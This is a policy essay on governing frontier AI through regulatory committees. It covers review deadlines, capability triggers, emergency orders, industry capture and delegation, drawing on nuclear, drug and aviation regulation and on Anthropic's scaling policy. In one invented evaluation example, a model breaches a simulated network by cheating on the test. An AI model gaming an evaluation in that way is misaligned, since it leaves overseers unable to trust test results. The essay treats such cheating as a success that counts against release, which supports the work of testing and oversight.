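President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, requires the NRC to make a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months. It enforces the limit by capping the hourly fees that the NRC may recover from applicants, which gives the agency a financial reason to finish on time. The order also gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to rewrite its regulations.

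A year after the order, the NRC (2026) reported several quick decisions. It had renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest renewal review ever, and issued a construction permit to TerraPower, a company planning an advanced reactor in Wyoming. But TerraPower had applied 14 months before Trump signed the order, and it needs a separate licence to operate the plant. No application filed after the order could reach the 18-month limit before late November 2026, so the early results are weak evidence of whether the NRC can meet that limit.

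The NRC had more difficulty with its regulations. It had 33 rulemakings under way, compared with a usual three to six a year, and hoped to finish in about two years what would normally take five to seven. In March 2026 officials said they were on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By 20 May the agency had completed 5 of 27 planned rules. According to the American Nuclear Society, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, then said that some might miss the deadline, partly because staff had to review public comments. One finished rule, a licensing system for advanced reactors, came nearly two years before a deadline set by Congress, but seven years after Congress asked for it in January 2019.

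Critics doubt that the NRC can move this fast safely. Axios' *Trump nuclear orders aim to greatly speed reactor construction* (2025) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who warned of safety and reliability problems and of damage to the regulatory stability that investors want. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports nuclear power, said the orders would need adequate staff and funding to work. The NRC says its shorter environmental reviews still meet every requirement, and that it completed one for a fuel factory with 40% fewer resources. If faster reviews miss faults, the evidence may not appear until the plants have run for years.

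### Do deadlines make decisions worse?

The best evidence on this question comes from drug approvals. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. After the deadlines were introduced, approvals clustered in the last weeks before them. Drugs approved in those weeks were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons or to need a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

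*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the comparison with 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year of application, the company's experience, the number of existing treatments and whether the drug had priority. Downing and colleagues, a separate team, found a smaller effect when they counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and public safety notices together.

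| Study | Safety problem | Near-deadline approvals compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2008 | Withdrawal | 5.5 times the odds | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2008 | Black-box warning | 4.4 times the odds | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 | Withdrawal | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 | Black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
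| Downing and colleagues, 2017 | Any of the three kinds | 1.9 times the rate | 1.2 to 3.1 |

(The 2012 intervals follow from the published standard errors.) The intervals for withdrawals are very wide because regulators seldom withdraw a drug. The three studies cover many of the same drugs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

The FDA rejected the 2008 findings. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could refuse approval if it had any doubt about safety. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) later argued the FDA's side by reanalysing the 2012 data. It said the data contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious confounding factors. After addressing both, it found that the link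 was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Even if the link is real, haste may not be the cause. Reviewers probably approve straightforward drugs early and spend the whole period on the difficult ones, which would have more problems under any timetable. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety problems, which fits this explanation. The 2012 study grouped early approvals with those made after the deadline, so its main comparison cannot rule this explanation out. A better test would compare drugs approved just before the deadline with equally difficult ones approved just after it.

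There is also some evidence of haste. Carpenter et al. (2012) found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, although they were less certain that this held for approvals in the final two months. In 2003, FDA staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported harms, including deaths. No law sets those dates, so abolishing legal deadlines might not stop regulators from rushing.

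It is also uncertain whether longer reviews would help much. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that reviewers could not have detected most of the later problems from the information they had. But the study used only information that was easy to quantify, and an experienced reviewer might notice other signs.

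The evidence suggests that an AI committee facing a deadline should have options besides approval and refusal, though it does not justify giving the committee unlimited time. De Mooy proposes a fixed set of outcomes for reviews of frontier models, including limited deployment and a short, time-limited delay to gather more evidence. In a Cato Institute brief, Cohen and colleagues suggest putting some of the drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second look. An AI committee could do the same with some of the models it approves when several developers submit them in the same week.

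### A trigger from measurement to action

A committee can save time in a dispute by agreeing in advance on a trigger, a condition that starts a stated action once it is met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, began with such triggers. For instance, if a model reached a certain level of ability in biology, Anthropic would add stricter safeguards. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly guard against chemical and biological weapons made by people with modest resources and expertise. They include classifiers that check both requests and answers.

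In an invented example of a trigger, a committee agrees that if a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than 20% of attempts, its developer may offer it only to vetted users. The members set this rule months before any particular model is in dispute. They also specify the simulated network, the tools available to the model and the number of hours per attempt, and they decide to count an attempt as a success if the model gets into the network by cheating.

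When a developer submits its final model, the committee's staff run 40 attempts and the model succeeds in 6, or 15%. That is below the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. The developer can release the model to everyone if the rule uses the measured rate, but only to vetted users if it uses the top of the interval.

Using the top of the interval gives the developer a reason to supply more evidence. Suppose it pays for 400 supervised attempts and the model succeeds in 60. The rate is still 15%, but the interval narrows to between 12% and 19%, so staff lift the restriction without calling a meeting. If the new tests put the rate at 25%, the restriction stays, and the developer can appeal to the full committee. Members still have to debate how much risk to accept, but they do so before they know which company would benefit.

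### When the review period runs out

Members also have to decide in advance what happens if a review reaches its deadline without a result. Release by default, which De Mooy favours, protects developers from officials who never finish, but it also rewards a developer that hands over its incident logs on the last day. The deadline also has to be clear. De Mooy notes that the government never defined when the review period for GPT-5.6 began or what could extend it.

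From 1938 to 1962, the FDA worked under a similar default. A company could sell a new drug if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the application incomplete. Each time, this restarted the review period, and without those restarts the company could have sold the drug by default. She was still asking for data when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961. Congress then required the FDA's positive approval before a company could sell a new drug.

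The FDA still uses a release default for clinical trials, which can begin 30 days after a company applies unless the agency stops them. A trial exposes a limited number of closely monitored patients, and the FDA can halt it, whereas an approved drug may reach millions of people. AI regulators could similarly allow a limited release on the developer's own servers if 30 days pass without a decision, but hold an open-weight model until they decide. The review period should start only when the developer has supplied everything on a published list. If the default is to hold the model, the developer also needs a way to make a stalled committee decide, such as an appeal to a court.

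### Orders that lapse and panels on call

During an incident, one official could issue an emergency order that lapses after a fixed period unless the committee confirms it. Britain used this arrangement for its first Covid lockdown rules, which took effect at once but would lapse after 28 days, not counting parliamentary recesses, unless both Houses approved them. By contrast, the June 2026 order against Anthropic applied "until further notice".

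An order that lapses automatically also spares members a vote to restore the model, which they might be afraid to cast. The model would return unless a majority agreed that the danger justified the restriction. But a deadlocked committee could release a dangerous model by failing to act. The law could reduce that risk by letting members extend an order once, for a few days, if they name the evidence they are waiting for.

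A small duty panel could replace the single official. Two or three members would be on call at any time, with power to act for the whole committee, much as three judges usually decide a case for a US appeals court. If members are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, compared with 68% for five. The smaller panel would be slightly less accurate but easier to convene at night.

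A panel's decision could, however, depend on who was on duty. In March 2012 the US biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 to publish Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper. A panel of three picked at random from those 18 members would have had about a one-in-four chance of reaching the opposite result. A panel's orders should therefore lapse within days unless the full committee confirms them. Since 1980 the NRC has had its chairman act alone in an emergency, which is even quicker but depends on one person's judgement.

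### How triggers go stale, and why Anthropic dropped one

A trigger can become outdated by covering too few models or too many. The EU's AI Act and several American proposals use a threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model. According to De Mooy, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in a current federal bill. As developers learn to do more with less computing, they can build dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A test of dangerous skills can end up flagging every new model, including those whose safeguards make them safe to release.

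People can also abandon a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

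The first reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had added safeguards in doubtful cases as a precaution. It said such uncertain evidence was a weak basis for persuading other companies and governments to act.

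Anthropic also blamed slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. The highest levels of its policy would have required safeguards that it thought no company could achieve alone. For example, it cited a RAND Corporation report that found full protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Competition was also a factor, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

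Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals and promised to grade its progress towards them. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In his newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi accuses the company of abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. The company has kept revising the policy and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July.

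Some of Anthropic's reasons would not apply to a regulator. A legal trigger would bind every developer in the country, so none would lose domestic customers by obeying it. A company can rewrite its own policy at any time, but an agency dropping a trigger would usually have to consult the public and defend the change in court. These procedures make rules slow to write, but they also make them harder to abandon under pressure.

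A regulator would have the same trouble with ambiguous tests. Anthropic handled the ambiguity by adding safeguards, which it could do at reasonable cost. A pause would have been far more expensive, and a committee that had to order one on equally ambiguous evidence would face strong pressure to explain the result away. A trigger would be easier to enforce if the action it required were modest and reversible, such as temporarily limiting access to vetted users. Legislators could set that action in law and require the committee to update the test every year, with the old test staying in force until the new one was ready.

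## Capture by the regulated industry

When a test result threatens a launch, the developer has more reason than anyone to persuade a committee to explain it away. Opponents of regulatory committees fear that members who hear such arguments for years will end up serving the companies they oversee. That can happen, but people also allege capture only because they dislike a decision, so there needs to be a way to check whether the claim is true.

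### What counts as capture

In the best-known theory of capture, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. Governments can keep new competitors out by law, which companies cannot do themselves. For example, when Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. A few firms gain a great deal from such a rule, while each voter loses too little to study the question.

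Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every regulation benefits somebody. Daniel Carpenter, who also led the studies of drug deadlines, and the historian David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should do three things:

- say what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
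- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to explain a good part of the change.

Under this test, a decision that favours industry does not prove capture, because the regulator may have made an honest mistake or the industry may have been right. Carpenter and Moss admit that this strict standard will miss some real cases. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, and call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulator than without one.

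Stigler worried about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades has been "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules or their enforcement. In AI, large developers might support a licence that start-ups cannot afford, or press a committee to relax its safety tests. Other groups could also try to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, health-care companies and many others, who might want a central regulator to protect them.

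### Money, information and outlook

Companies can reward regulators with fees, research grants or later jobs. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, drug companies paid 66 of 107 doctors after they had advised the FDA on drug approvals, and 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs later worked or consulted for the industry. These figures do not show that the hope of a reward changed anyone's decision, since companies hire people who understand their products. Patents provide better evidence. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that other inventors cited those patents less often.

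Companies can also influence regulators by controlling information. They may withhold it or supply so much technical material that officials and public-interest groups cannot keep up. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this second tactic "information capture" in 2010. In 2006 Jason and Susan Yackee studied more than 30 US federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Businesses may have sent better evidence, but groups that cannot afford to produce evidence are still at a disadvantage.

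Regulators who already see the world as the industry does may favour it without being bribed or misled. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Officials who spend every day with company engineers may adopt their assumptions without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if the companies had deliberately promoted those assumptions for their own benefit. They are similarly cautious about an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the federal railway commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that Olney expected capture, though scholars have often cited it as proof that capture happened.

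### Conflicts of interest on drug panels

In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel considered three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, including Vioxx, which Merck had withdrawn five months earlier. The panel agreed that all three increased the risk of heart disease but supported keeping Celebrex and Bextra on the market and letting Vioxx return. The New York Times then found that ten of the 32 members had recently worked for companies that made or planned to sell such drugs. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* reports how the votes would have gone without them.

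| Drug | Full panel (for–against) | Ten members with industry ties | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bextra | 17–13, two abstentions | 9–1 | 8–12 |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten members who had ties to industry, the panel would have opposed both drugs. But the ties may not have caused the votes. Some members said the real division was between doctors who treated arthritis and specialists in drug safety. California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA's COX-2 Inhibitor Panel's Financial Ties to Industry* gives figures that fit this explanation. Members from the FDA's arthritis committee supported Bextra 7–0 and Vioxx 6–1, whereas those from its drug safety committee opposed Bextra 7–2 and split 5–5 on Vioxx. However, painkiller companies are also most likely to hire arthritis specialists, so we cannot separate the two causes from one vote. Despite the panel's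 support for both drugs, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra in April, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

The COX-2 vote was unusual. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings of FDA drug panels from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict, but members rarely had to withdraw. For 76 meetings with a suitable vote on a particular drug, the researchers recalculated the result without the conflicted voters. The margin usually became less favourable to the drug, but the outcome never changed. The finding is more convincing because it came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over undisclosed conflicts.

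Members also did not simply vote in favor of their sponsors. Those with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were about 20% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Members with ties to the maker itself were not measurably more likely to do so, but this test covered only 11 meetings.

A larger study did find a bias towards sponsors. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. The ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting yes, these ratios would imply chances of about 69% and 88%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear bias.

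Such biases matter because the FDA usually follows its panels, and they would matter most in close votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the agency and its advisers disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. In 2021, it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its panel's advice. A congressional inquiry later found inappropriate collaboration between the agency and the drug's maker, as Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) recount in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. Replacing a committee with officials would therefore not remove the danger of capture.

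### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is led by a single administrator, relied on Boeing for staff as well as evidence when it certified the 737 MAX. Because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, it handled differently when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

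US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all such work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

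The agency also misunderstood the software. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about this change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency, although a jury acquitted one of them the following year.

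After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the tail moved on its own. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't changed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

That decision was easier to defend at the time than it seems in hindsight, because the estimate of 15 crashes covered some 4,800 aircraft over as long as 45 years. Spread evenly, that is one crash per 14,400 aircraft-years (4,800 × 45 / 15), or less than a 1% chance of a crash in the next three months among the roughly 350 aircraft then in service. But the calculation assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly to a failure, which was far too optimistic when one crew had just responded incorrectly. The second crash came about three months later. The FAA grounded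 the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had done so.

Parts of this history fit the strict definition of capture. Boeing employees misled officials about a safety system, and the company gained by avoiding costly pilot training. In 2020 the House Transportation Committee reported that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions, including the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. Boeing also lobbied for a 2018 law that expanded delegation, though Congress passed it too late to affect the MAX's certification.

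Other parts of the case fit a lack of expertise better than capture. The FAA delegated work partly because it lacked the staff to do it, and regulators elsewhere shared its optimism about how pilots would react. Nobody has shown that pressure from Boeing led the FAA to let the aircraft fly after the first crash. The two problems also reinforced each other, since officials who delegated the detailed work had fewer chances to learn how the aircraft behaved. A committee in charge of the same agency would have received the same analysis. Congress later required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf and banned companies from interfering with their work.

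### How AI companies could capture a regulator

AI regulators would depend on companies in similar ways. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features that make an industry prone to capturing its regulators: rapid innovation, better information than the regulators have, and concentrated resources. Officials who recognise their ignorance seek help from experts, many of whom work for the companies with the most at stake.

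Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early account of how industry capture happens. In 15 interviews, experts described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Most experts were worried about missing or weak regulation, which is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers against competitors. The interviews show how well-placed observers think influence works, but they cannot show how much it changed policy.

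One case comes closer to meeting the test that Carpenter and Moss propose. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, according to documents that *Time* published in 2023, and the text that the European Parliament approved that year did not treat them that way. OpenAI's intent is clear, and the law moved in the direction it wanted. But other companies lobbied too, legislators later added separate duties for general-purpose models, and people can reasonably disagree about which version served the public better.

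Companies have since spent much more on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes what it considers excessive regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. This split makes it harder for the whole industry to capture a committee, though one company could still seek rules that hurt its rivals.

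Career ties are hard to avoid because so few people have worked on frontier models outside the companies that build them. Owning shares in these companies makes the problem worse. At the valuations reported for Anthropic, a stake worth $1,000 at the start of 2023 could have been worth about $225,000 by mid-2026, ignoring dilution. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded advisers with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. A researcher who spent a year or two at an AI company could easily hold more than that in shares.

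A regulator can also lose leaders if it excludes everyone who has worked in the industry. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to run the government's AI testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so the decision may have had more to do with politics than with conflicts of interest.

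### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

A committee might rely on test results from an outside firm hired by the model's developer. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with the "issuer-pays" system of credit ratings, in which a company that sells a bond pays an agency to judge how likely the company is to repay investors. The agency has a reason to be generous because the company can take its next bond to another agency. According to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

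Bad forecasts of house prices also contributed to those ratings, so the 1970s provide better evidence about the effect of payment. Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged only investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Standard & Poor's had given lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds until it too began charging issuers, after which the gap disappeared. The timing suggests that who paid affected the ratings, though higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate.

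AI evaluators can depend on developers even when developers don't pay them. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to test unreleased models, and a company unhappy with one report could refuse access to the next model. Mistakes may also be harder to detect in AI evaluations than in credit ratings. Investors learn within years whether a borrower repaid its debts, but a model wrongly judged safe might never be exploited by an attacker, so the error could go unnoticed.

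Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment with 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random to about half, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

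An AI committee could similarly choose the evaluator for each model and pay from a common fund. Random assignment would achieve less if only two or three organisations could do the work, because each developer would repeatedly be assigned the same ones. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that industry fund shared testing equipment but never the writing of standards.

### Safeguards and what they cost

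Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but it may not change who takes part. In 2002 the FDA told its panels to publish more about members' conflicts. Lurie and colleagues found that members then disclosed nearly all the required details, while the rates of conflict and withdrawal barely changed. But disclosure lets outsiders check whether a conflict could have decided a vote, as reporters did with the COX-2 panel.

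Recusal, where a member with a conflict of interest steps aside, offers more protection but can remove essential knowledge. In 2005, an FDA panel reviewed the diabetes drug muraglitazar without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. The panel recommended approval. Within weeks, outside cardiologists reported that the drug appeared to increase heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and its makers later abandoned it.

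A hypothetical example shows the trade-off in excluding experts with industry ties. Four members of a committee are each right 60% of the time, and a fifth, who used to work for the developer, is right 80% of the time. If all five judge honestly and independently, the majority will reject a dangerous model about 75% of the time. If the fifth always votes for the developer, that falls to 48%. If an outsider with no conflict of interest who is right only half the time replaces the fifth member, it is 65%. Exclusion therefore makes the committee 10 percentage points less likely to reject a dangerous model if the expert is honest and 17 points more likely if the expert is biased, so it helps only if the chance of bias exceeds about 38%. A committee could avoid much of the loss from excluding an honest expert by letting the expert give evidence and answer questions but not vote.

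Larger committees can keep working with more members recused. *The Political Sociology of NICE* gives figures for one committee of the British body that decides which medicines the National Health Service should pay for. Over 84 appraisals between 2009 and 2015, its members declared financial interests 222 times and were excluded 106 times. About 20 members attended each appraisal, so the committee could carry on without one or two. A five-member AI commission would find this much harder.

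Strict rules can reduce conflicts of interest. The share of members reporting conflicts on the US committee that recommends who should receive vaccines fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, according to The Sun (Malaysia). The study behind those figures suggests that limits on conflicts at the FDA and closer public scrutiny may explain the declines on federal vaccine panels, AJMC reports. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. nevertheless dismissed all 17 members in June 2025, after claiming that 97% had conflicts (CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*). A low rate of conflicts may therefore not protect a committee from being accused of them. AI regulators would also struggle to reach such low rates, because vaccine research has far more independent academics than AI research does.

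Cooling-off periods stop officials from going straight to a company they have regulated. Senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. AI staff already give up large salaries to work in government, and a year without industry work could make them refuse the job. The government could pay them during the wait, which would be expensive but would let it recruit people who expect to return to industry.

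Committees can also reserve a majority of seats for members of the public, as FINRA does on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts that shift the board's priorities. Independence is hard to verify on drug panels. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that 38% of FDA panel meetings from 2013 to 2022 included a patient or consumer representative active in a group that drug companies funded, but did not test whether this affected votes. An AI committee would need to check members' personal finances and the funding of their organisations.

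A compulsory levy on developers would separate a regulator's funding from individual reviews. Industry fees of this kind covered 75% of the FDA's budgets for reviewing drugs in 2017, up from 27% in 1993. Forrest and colleagues describe conflicting findings about their effect. One study linked the fees to a 34% fall in average review time that extra resources could not explain, while another attributed faster reviews to additional staff, regardless of who paid for them. The first study also found that the fees reduced the advantage of large, research-intensive firms. A levy may therefore make a regulator fairer between companies but more eager to please the industry as a whole. Congress renews the FDA's fees every five years after the agency negotiates with drug companies, which gives the companies regular influence over the agency's targets. An AI levy would be safer if legislators set it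 for longer periods and developers had no part in setting the committee's goals.

A committee could use experts with industry ties without relying on their neutrality by appointing one specialist to argue for a model's release and another to argue against it, and giving both the same logs and test results. The COX-2 panel had a similar split by accident, since its arthritis and drug safety specialists tended to disagree. The arrangement would take time, and two determined advocates might exaggerate a small uncertainty. It would also fail if the developer could veto the specialist arguing against release, so the committee would have to appoint that person itself and guarantee them access to the model.

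## Legal authority and political independence

A committee can guarantee its own specialists access to a model only if the law gives it power over the developer. Elected officials would have to grant that power, and they might later ignore the committee, dismiss its members or abolish it.

### Why legislators delegate

Elected officials delegate a decision when they let an appointed body make it within limits the officials set. Legislators often do this because they lack expertise. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran modelled a legislature's choice between writing a detailed policy itself, when it may get the facts wrong, and delegating to an agency that knows the facts better but may have different aims.

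A simplified version places safety rules on a scale from loose to strict. Legislators' loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one they would want if they knew everything. If they write the rule themselves, they miss by a random error with variance σ². A committee has a smaller random error, with variance s², but prefers rules b points stricter or looser than the legislators would. The expected loss is σ² without delegation and s² + b² with it, so legislators should delegate when

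b² < σ² − s².

If σ is 3 and s is 1, they should delegate as long as the difference in aims is less than about 2.8 points (√8).

Legislators know little about frontier AI, so σ is large, which favours delegation in the model. But they can't measure b in advance. When a committee makes a surprising decision, they may not be able to tell whether it learned something new or wanted something different. They can set outer limits, such as a ban on delays of more than 90 days, but a limit might also prevent a longer delay that is justified.

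Politicians also delegate to make their promises believable. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so many governments leave rates to an independent central bank. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, with no clear difference in growth. Voters who dislike inflation may also be more likely to support an independent bank, so independence may not explain the whole difference. A government that promises to hold back unsafe AI models could also give in when a leading company threatens to launch abroad. Developers who expect this have less reason to pay for safeguards.

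These two motives call for different kinds of committee. A legislature that wants only expertise should appoint people who share its aims, and it should keep the power to replace them. To make a promise believable, it needs members who will uphold the promise when politicians would give in, and it has to make them hard to dismiss.

Politicians also delegate decisions to avoid blame. The US Congress had struggled for more than a decade to close unneeded military bases because local members defended each one. From 1988, it let an appointed commission draw up a list of closures that would take effect as a whole unless Congress rejected it. Congress rejected none of the five lists, so the bases closed and members could tell voters that the choice had not been theirs. But politicians can also use experts to hide their own responsibility, as British ministers did when they claimed to be "following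 the science" on Covid-19.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

Critics object on democratic grounds that experts have no special authority over how much danger the public should accept. Suppose a committee agrees that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling a disaster and would greatly speed up medical research. A biologist is no better qualified than a bus driver to say whether the risk is worth taking. But the committee would decide for both, and neither could vote its members out.

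Defenders of delegation reply that elected officials can set the goal and let experts decide how to meet it. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target, now 2%, and a Bank of England committee has set interest rates aimed at meeting it. Legislators could likewise set the highest acceptable chance of an AI disaster, and a committee could decide which models exceed it.

This division works less well for AI than for inflation. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so everyone can see when the Bank misses its target. Nobody can check whether the chance of a rare disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. A committee could therefore change the goal in practice through technical choices, such as whether a model that cheats on a test has passed it.

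Legislators also tend to avoid putting a number on acceptable risk. US law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power, and the NRC's own commissioners set a figure in 1986. They said the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk that people living nearby already faced from other accidents.

An AI committee could propose thresholds, explain what each would cost and how much risk it would leave, and ask elected officials to approve one before any model is in dispute. The officials would then stay out of individual cases. Voters would keep some control over the level of risk, and a minister could not easily loosen the rule for a favoured company.

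### From advice to shutdown

A committee's possible powers range from giving advice to shutting down a model that people already use.

| Power | What the committee could do | Comparable power elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Publish an opinion that officials may reject | FDA drug panels |
| Demand information | Require test results, logs or access to a model | European Commission, under the AI Act |
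| Set conditions | Allow release only to vetted users, for example | NRC reactor licences |
| Stop a release | Refuse permission before launch | FDA drug approval |
| Order a shutdown | Withdraw a model already in use | Power proposed in California |

A committee's stronger powers, such as stopping a release, depend on weaker ones, such as demanding information. Without the power to demand information, a committee would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to show it. A committee might still have considerable influence if it could only demand information and publish its conclusions, because customers and legislators would read them. Stronger powers do more damage when members are wrong, so the law needs to give developers better ways to challenge their use.

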